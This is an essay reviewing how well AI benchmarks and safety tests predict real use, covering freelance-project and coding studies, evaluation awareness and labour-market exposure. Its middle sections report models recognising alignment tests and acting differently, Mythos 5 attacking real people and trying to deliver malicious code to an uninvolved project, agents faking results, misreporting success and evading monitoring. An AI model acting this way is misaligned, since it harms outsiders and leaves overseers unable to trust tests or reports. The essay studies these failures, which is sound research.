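*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected the projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share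 of projects on which the agent succeeds.

The index also leaves out some kinds of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require a team and those that require talking to the client, such as tutoring. They excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because it was hard to judge on their platform. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be worse than people at much of the work that freelancers sell.

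### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model of that name had a rate of 41.3%, which would be 99 projects. No other model in the same table scored above about 21%. Sampling error on 240 projects is about 6 points either way, which is too small to explain the rise.

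Part of the rise comes from better set-ups. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an update in July 2026 in which Fable 5 reached 16.1%. The agents could now work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The rise therefore reflects the set-up as well as the models, though this matters little to a buyer who can use the same set-up.

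Judging will also get harder as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they saw was bad. Two people who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is a poor guide to how well people agree on work that is nearly good enough. Language models can't yet replace the human judges. In the July update, automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. That model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D design, which a judge could detect only by opening the design itself.

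The automation rate also counts a cheap logo and a $10,000 project equally. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Still, clients had once paid for most of these projects, and an agent that completes two in five of them on its own can do far more useful work than one that completes one in 40. That improvement matters much more to potential users than a similar rise in an exam score would.

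### How checking reduces the time saved

Potential users still have to find out which two-fifths are good. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what this does to the time saved. In their simplest case, an expert asks a model to do a task, checks the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

Time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work alone (H) and 109 minutes to check the model's result (R). GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as an expert, so its working time (M) was about 4.5 minutes. The chance that its result was good enough (w) was 39%, the share of the time its work beat the professional's. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the average total is 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404). Checking and redoing therefore reduce the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

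By the same formula, a higher score might change nothing for users. With these figures, checking takes a bit more than a quarter as long as doing the task, so using the model saves time only if w is above about 28%. If w rose from 5% to 20%, the expert would still be better off working alone, and GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed experts down. A rise from 39% to 80% would increase the gain from 1.12-fold to about 2.1-fold, but even a perfect model couldn't exceed 3.6-fold unless people checked its work faster or stopped checking it.

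These figures are calculated from a formula rather than observed in people at work. In practice, an expert might correct a flawed draft instead of starting again, which would save more time. The formula also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that nobody catches. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's results on the tasks it lost rated about 3% of those results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

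### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied people at work during an unplanned loss of access to Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive cut off all of its customers. Access returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0%.

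Hua studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line that credits the model, so Hua could often tell which model a developer had used. She followed 297 developers who had credited Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never credited Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged, or made part of the project, within seven days.

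Different people use the two models, so comparing their overall merge rates would have been misleading. In a separate sample from July and August, developers merged pull requests naming Opus 4.8 more often than those naming Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points. When Hua compared only work by the same developer on the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

Looking only at Fable 5's users before and after the suspension would also have been risky, since a holiday or a fault at GitHub could have changed everyone's merge rate. Hua therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the affected group:

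Effect = (users with Fable 5 − users without it) − (controls in the same two periods)

Suppose the users' merge rate falls from 93% while they have Fable 5 to 91% during the suspension, and the controls' rate falls from 92% to 91% between the same dates. Then 1 point of the users' 2-point fall probably has a cause other than the suspension, and the estimated effect of having Fable 5 is 1 point. This estimate is right only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the suspension. The groups can start at different rates, but nothing else can affect only one of them at that time.

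Hua's full model makes this comparison for individual pull requests:

Merged = developer + day + β₀ × before release + β₁ × first access + β₃ × access restored + error

Merged is 1 if the developer's pull request was merged within a week and 0 otherwise. The developer term allows for people who always merge more or less than others, and the day term allows for changes that affect everyone. The β terms measure how far the Fable 5 group's merge rate in each period differs from its rate during the suspension, after allowing for the controls. The main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃, which correspond to the two periods with Fable 5.

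Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a check, Hua compared two periods without Fable 5, the weeks before its release and the suspension, so the true effect should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate shows that the method can produce differences larger than 1.4 points when the model hasn't changed.

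She then studied five ordinary upgrades in 2026, in which the new model scored about 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) from the week before to the week after. These developers chose to switch, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension, but the estimate is more precise. The number of pull requests they merged per week rose by 2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) compared with developers who didn't switch.

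### Could the merge rate have shown an improvement?

Before the upgrades, developers already merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week, and 84% of developers merged every one. Even a perfect model couldn't have raised the merge rate by much more than 5 points. It might not have raised it at all, because people also abandon changes for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a client no longer wanting a feature.

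Most of the developers also approved their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, authors did 95% of the merging, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait was under half an hour. So a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. It doesn't show whether the code was good, how useful it was or how long it took to write. If Fable 5 had helped someone finish a task in one hour instead of three, the merge rate would have been the same.

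To address this problem, Hua looked at outcomes with more room to change. About 75% of pull requests were merged within an hour, and access to Fable 5 changed that share by 0.0 points, though the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8. Among developers who had left at least one pull request unmerged before an upgrade, the merge rate changed by −1.3 points (−6.9 to +4.3) compared with those who didn't switch. The share of pull requests that failed an automated check also barely changed after the upgrades.

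These results make a large improvement in the code less likely, but they don't rule out a useful gain in productivity. Of Hua's outcomes, merged pull requests per week is the closest to finished work, and its interval includes a 10% rise, which would be worth a lot to most employers. A corrected typo also counts the same as a major new feature in this measure. Hua found no sign that developers gave newer models harder tasks, but her data on the size of pull requests were noisy. Those naming Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines of code than the same developers' other work, with an interval from 9% fewer to 48% more.

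The suspension study also covers a small and unusual share of work. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. When Fable 5 came back, its former users credited it in 27% of their pull requests, down from 82% before the suspension. Adjusting for this raises the estimated effect on a pull request that actually used Fable 5 to 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

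The study is therefore good evidence that better models did not noticeably raise the share of code that developers chose to keep. Its title claims that better models didn't help developers get more work done, which goes further than the data. Hua agrees that measuring the time saved would take a randomised trial.

Her explanation for the result is more persuasive than the title. She suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. She cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. Results from the Remote Labor Index, which tested the same two models on projects that both usually failed, fit this explanation. In July, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects and Opus 4.8 8.3%, although Fable 5's larger budget may explain part of the gap. If she is right, a better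 model would help most with work that people have not yet tried to hand over, and they may take months to discover that they can.

### METR's trial and the judgement of maintainers

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

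That result is now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and in February 2026 it estimated that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. Both experiments compared AI with no AI, so they don't measure what a better model adds. They also show that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed, so a survey of satisfied users would be weak evidence that a new model helps people get more done.

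METR has also studied whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published in March 2026, maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide what code the projects accept, reviewed code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting about a third of the human-written code that the projects had accepted. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would, so some of the rejected code might have needed only small changes.

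Maintainers rejected about half of the working code in METR's study, while code authors in Hua's study merged almost everything. The difference suggests that acceptance depends heavily on who judges the code. A better model could get much more code accepted, but only in projects where someone other than the author reviews it.

### Twenty-eight cases chosen because they failed

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) list 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well by some measure but disappointed in practice. They conclude that the gap is systematic.

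The list can't support that conclusion. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't describe how they searched for cases, and they present the list as documented examples of divergence, so it excludes systems that scored well and then worked well. Similarly, a list of 28 bridges that collapsed after passing an inspection wouldn't show whether inspections work. Several cases involve older software that isn't generative, such as the criminal risk score COMPAS. One is an inference from memory research that tested no AI system.

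The cases are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. In one, a health programme used a system that predicted patients' future costs to find those who needed extra care. At the same score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. In other cases, students complete more assignments with AI but may learn less, or average scores hide failures for particular groups.

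Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring an AI system's utility, the change in what a person can do after using it:

Utility = capability after − capability before

The reference point can be the person's ability before they started using the system or their current ability without it. The distinction is useful because a student may write better essays with a chatbot but worse ones alone. A simple before-and-after comparison would also count what the student learned from teachers that term as an effect of the chatbot, so it needs a control group for the same reason as in Hua's study.

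### Do commonsense tests predict applied tasks?

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested predictive validity directly in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, without choosing cases by their outcome. They gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The same models then did eight applied tasks, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what a person with a mistaken belief would think.

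The scores were good predictors for only a few tasks. To test whether the scores would help someone choose an unfamiliar model, Gevers and Daelemans predicted each model family's results from those of the other five. Adding the commonsense scores improved the predictions most for tasks about false beliefs and about whether stories were physically possible, where the predictions then accounted for nearly half of the variation in accuracy. The predictions were useless for sarcasm and for one test of emotions. On average, a model's rank on an applied task differed by six places from its rank on a commonsense test, and at best about one model was in the top three on both.

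A test's label wasn't a reliable guide to what the test predicted, either. Scores on a test of social common sense predicted performance on social tasks better than on other tasks, but they had no clear advantage over scores on the other commonsense tests. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and scores on unrelated tests, none of the remaining correlations was statistically significant, though 23 models are too few to detect a modest correlation.

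They also included revised versions of the four tests, two with bad questions removed and two with the questions reworded. These predicted performance on the applied tasks no better than the originals did. For WinoGrande, a test of identifying what an ambiguous word refers to, the correlation with the false-belief task was 0.88 for the original and 0.35 for the reworded version. The rewording may have removed real flaws, but the test's designers need to check separately whether it also improved prediction.

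The applied tasks are small tests, with between 31 and about 200 questions each, so noise may explain some of the weak predictions. The models chose between fixed answers, which is far from producing finished work, and most of them were old and all were small or medium-sized. The study shows that scores can fail to predict results even on another test, where prediction should be easier than in an office.

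### A trial that could settle the question

An experiment could settle this by comparing a higher-scoring model with a lower-scoring one on work that people need done. Developers at a software company could list several hundred tasks in advance. A computer would assign each task to one of the two models at random, without telling the developer which. Fixing the list first would stop developers from saving the hard tasks for the model they thought was stronger. Developers held tasks back in METR's second experiment, but they would have less reason to do so here because they would have AI for every task.

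The outcome measure needs to be able to show either improvement or decline. The company could measure the total hours until an independent reviewer accepts the work, including time spent on checking and corrections, and count the faults found over the next few months. If reviewers accepted 50% of first attempts with the older model, about 385 tasks per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with the newer one. The company would need more tasks if a few developers did most of them, because results from the same developer would be related.

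Such a trial should include tasks that people don't yet give to AI, since that is where a better model may help most. Even then, a task list fixed in advance would miss projects that nobody would think of starting with the older model. To include those projects, the company could randomly assign whole teams to one model or the other for six months and compare what they deliver to customers. That would take many more people, and both models might be out of date by the end.

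## Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

Before a company releases a model, it also needs to know how often the model will lie, cheat or ignore limits. Tests of this are harder to design than tests of ability. As the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, they have to establish what a model will do when it gets a chance to misbehave, not just what it can do.

Some researchers think tests can predict how a model behaves in use if they resemble real use closely enough. Others doubt this because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, though engineers had programmed them to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests,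 which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions that it may be in a test in its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers or acts. This misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, though the question may suggest a test. The two methods can give very different results. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked.

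Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity, according to the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting little or nothing about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

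A test can be useless if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and concluded that it couldn't get meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. This meant that the model's behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, not that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's own assessment found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 had, but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so.

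Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of the older GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less often, so the lower rate is not necessarily good news.

### The UK investigation of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that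 this caused no real-world harm.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They measured how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
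| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 carried out an attack, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often where there are fewer practical obstacles. When it stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about such obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly about the attack being harmful or outside the task.

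### Better behaviour or better recognition?

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less and said far more often that they might be in an alignment test. Better training may have taught them to respect limits, or they may be as prone to attack as Mythos 5 was but better at recognising tests. Either change would lower the attack rate in the test, but only the first would make the models safer to use.

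Suppose a model never attacks when it detects an alignment test, and attacks in 60% of all other runs. If it detects 2% of the tests, its measured attack rate is about 59% (0.98 × 60%). If a later version detects 98% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1%, although the model is just as dangerous in use.

In this example, recognition could explain the whole improvement only if Opus 5 recognised nearly every test, including many it may not have mentioned recognising. That is possible, but some of the improvement could easily be real. Järviniemi and colleagues don't rule this out, but say they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause of the improvement.

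When Anthropic replayed a Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because the models were right, Anthropic doesn't know how far the results apply to the real world.

A model that believes its environment is fake can also look worse than it is, because it may attack more readily when it thinks no real person is involved, as people do in video games. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. A model in real use could wrongly conclude that its environment is fake and harm people. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, often giving reasons that didn't support that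 conclusion.

A more direct way to measure the effect of awareness is to change what a model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work, and they cover a single task. But they suggest that two successive versions of a model can react very differently to the same information.

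OpenAI has evidence that tests can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

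The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. An agent that thinks a test is about persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would heed in real use. This may also explain why peralice's sentence, which mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark, had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. Some of OpenAI's gap may arise because test designers tend to choose hard cases, and equally hard ones are difficult to find in real use. To correct for awareness, a company has to measure the gap for each model and kind of test rather than assume that every model behaves worse after release.

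### Questionnaires and agents

Some safety tests consist only of questions about what a model would do in a described situation, so the model never has to act. In one question from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, the model is a babysitter and can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence about the safety of agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions.

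Using a questionnaire to judge an agent's safety assumes that a model's answers predict its behaviour once it has tools, and that its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption. A questionnaire gives the model the relevant facts and usually a few possible answers. An agent may have to find those facts among many messages and files, then choose from an enormous range of actions over many steps.

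One example is a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model is told about the situation and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. At work, an agent might learn of its replacement from an email among others about lunch plans and fire safety, with no one suggesting that it could copy itself. The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report it accurately.

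Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their reasons preliminary and say the question is still open. AISI's investigation provides unusually direct evidence for their view. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

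Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under conditions in which they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, gave the same answer but didn't attack. All seven would therefore have scored similarly on a questionnaire, which would have missed this difference in behaviour. The result depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

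These were all hacking exercises, so they can't show how large the gap is elsewhere. Questionnaires can still show whether a model knows how people judge an action. They are also more informative about a chatbot that only gives advice, because its answers are its behaviour. But if the clinic chain lets its chatbot book and cancel appointments, giving it a copy of the booking system with a full diary is a much better test than asking whether it would ever cancel an urgent appointment.

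### What a clean record can show

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can have failures too rare for a test to find. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

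A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail in up to about 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 times in a million. The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the upper limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in AISI's 100 exercises. If each exercise counts as one independent test, the same formula shows that its attack rate in similar exercises could still be as high as 3%.

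Like a benchmark's confidence interval, this limit leaves out any difference between the test cases and real use. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 had done well in the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the model could pass without recognising that it was being tested.

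### Tests built from real conversations and incidents

Replaying real conversations can make tests more like real use. *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the original response and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then check the new responses for deception and other misbehaviour. This exposed what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do arithmetic and behaved as if it had searched for something.

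Replayed conversations contain fewer signs of a test and cover subjects in roughly the proportions that users do. They can also produce forecasts a company can check. If a new model deceived the user in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the company would expect about 200 cases in the first million after release. It could then use the same monitors to count the actual cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes this kind of deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. Hsu and Arnesen report that the company is also starting to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. For the six models they studied, a forecast based directly on the tests would have been too pessimistic.

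Replaying old conversations tests a new model only on what people asked an old one, and a more capable model will attract new requests. Replaying also works better for a single answer than for an agent. If the new agent sends a different email from the old one, someone has to invent the reply, and the test becomes a simulation again. Monitors can miss misbehaviour both before and after release, so a forecast of misbehaviour can match the number of cases later counted and still be too low.

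Outsiders without access to private logs, such as those Clio analyses, can study public ones. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Each behaviour therefore appeared in about 170 sessions, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate, but the developers whose sessions were collected may not be typical.

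Companies can also build tests from past failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into tests. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is evidence that most safety tests lack. But OpenAI also changed its training and monitoring, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the tests predicted. Tests based on past incidents also can't cover failures that haven't happened yet, which included sycophancy on that scale until April 2025.

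More realistic test environments would give models fewer clues that they are being tested, but progress is hard to judge by how often they mention being tested. In an earlier AISI study of coding assistants, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. In its 2026 investigation, AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation so often.

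The real world is the most realistic place to test an agent, but mistakes there can harm people. Internet access made AISI's July exercise more realistic, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people, and AISI no longer provides it by default. A company could instead give a new agent real work and have a person approve every action that affects anyone outside the company. The company would then see what the agent tried to do without letting it do harm. But an agent may act more carefully if it can detect that a person will check each action than it would when working alone.

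## Can effects on a whole society be traced to AI?

A model could behave in use exactly as expected from its tests and still put many people out of work. Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) attributes part of this disagreement to limited knowledge of how labour markets absorb a new technology in its early years.

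### Capability or adoption?

Some people expect measures of AI's capabilities to forecast social change. A firm can't give AI work that no model can do, and tests such as GDPval can show signs of change earlier than economic statistics. Better models may also remove obstacles to their own adoption. A company would have much less to reorganise if an agent could learn its software and work out what needed doing. On this view, small effects so far are weak evidence about later ones. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

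That essay is a reply to "AI as Normal Technology", in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

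Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, how often and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example supports both sides, because users were slow to change their habits, but a better product made that change unnecessary.

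Adoption surveys can be just as ambiguous. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 reported using AI, up from 40% two years earlier. That figure counts a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

Past forecasts give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in a 2021 essay predicted AI's technical progress very accurately but, as he later conceded, was mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects. But he is only one forecaster, and employment offers a broader test.

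### How exposure scores connect AI to jobs

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. Most researchers start from O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks and abilities involved in hundreds of occupations. Edward Felten and colleagues linked AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, to human abilities, and then to the occupations that rely on those abilities. Songül Tolan and colleagues linked AI benchmarks to cognitive abilities, and then to tasks at work. They used the amount of research on each benchmark as a sign of where AI was advancing.

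In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks themselves. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, an occupation's exposure is the average:

Exposure = (tasks scoring 1 + 0.5 × tasks scoring 0.5) / all tasks

These ratings cover what is feasible, which may differ greatly from what people do. Anthropic's Economic Index instead matches real conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. It also separates automation, in which people hand a task to the model, from augmentation, in which they work on it with the model.

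In a labour-market study published in March 2026, Anthropic combined the two approaches into a measure called "observed exposure". A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight, and augmentation gets half. The average for an occupation is also weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

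In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasibility score was 94%, but Claude covered only 33% of the tasks. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of workers were in occupations with no coverage. Some gaps have little to do with ability. Eloundou and colleagues gave the task of authorising drug refills the full score of 1, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Observed exposure also depends on one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming, so it can miss tasks that people mostly do with other chatbots.

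The 2023 ratings were a good guide to where people would use AI. About 97% of the Claude usage that Anthropic matched to tasks was for tasks scoring 0.5 or 1. This is some of the best evidence for the view that capability forecasts change, but it doesn't show that the ratings can predict what will happen to people's jobs. Anthropic cites an earlier attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

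### From 60% exposure to 3% of working hours

Imagine an occupation of 30,000 insurance clerks whose work consists of ten tasks that take equal time. AI can do six of them. Firms that have adopted AI use it for two, and these firms employ a third of the clerks. The share of the occupation's work that involves AI is:

2/10 × 1/3 = 6.7%

A score for what AI can do would be 60%, nine times as high. If AI halves the time for each task, it saves 3.3% of the clerks' hours, equivalent to 1,000 full-time jobs. Employment needn't fall by 1,000, because firms might settle claims faster, attract more customers or give clerks other work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys of Danish workers, 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved to do other tasks in their job.

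An effect of 3% would also be hard to see, because a bad storm season or a mild recession could easily change the number of clerks by more than that.

Observed exposure would be in between. If the firms automate one of the two tasks and clerks do the other with the model's help, the score is 15% (1.5 out of 10). The score would be the same if every firm had adopted AI, as long as Claude's traffic already included enough of both tasks. So even a measure based on real conversations can leave out how widely firms have adopted AI.

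If every firm used AI for all six tasks, the saving would rise from 3.3% to 30% without any improvement in the model. Someone who expects capability to predict change would treat the 60% as a guide to the occupation's future. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask why two-thirds of the industry hasn't adopted AI, and whether a better model would change that.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by their Eloundou scores and compared employment at different ages.

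They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

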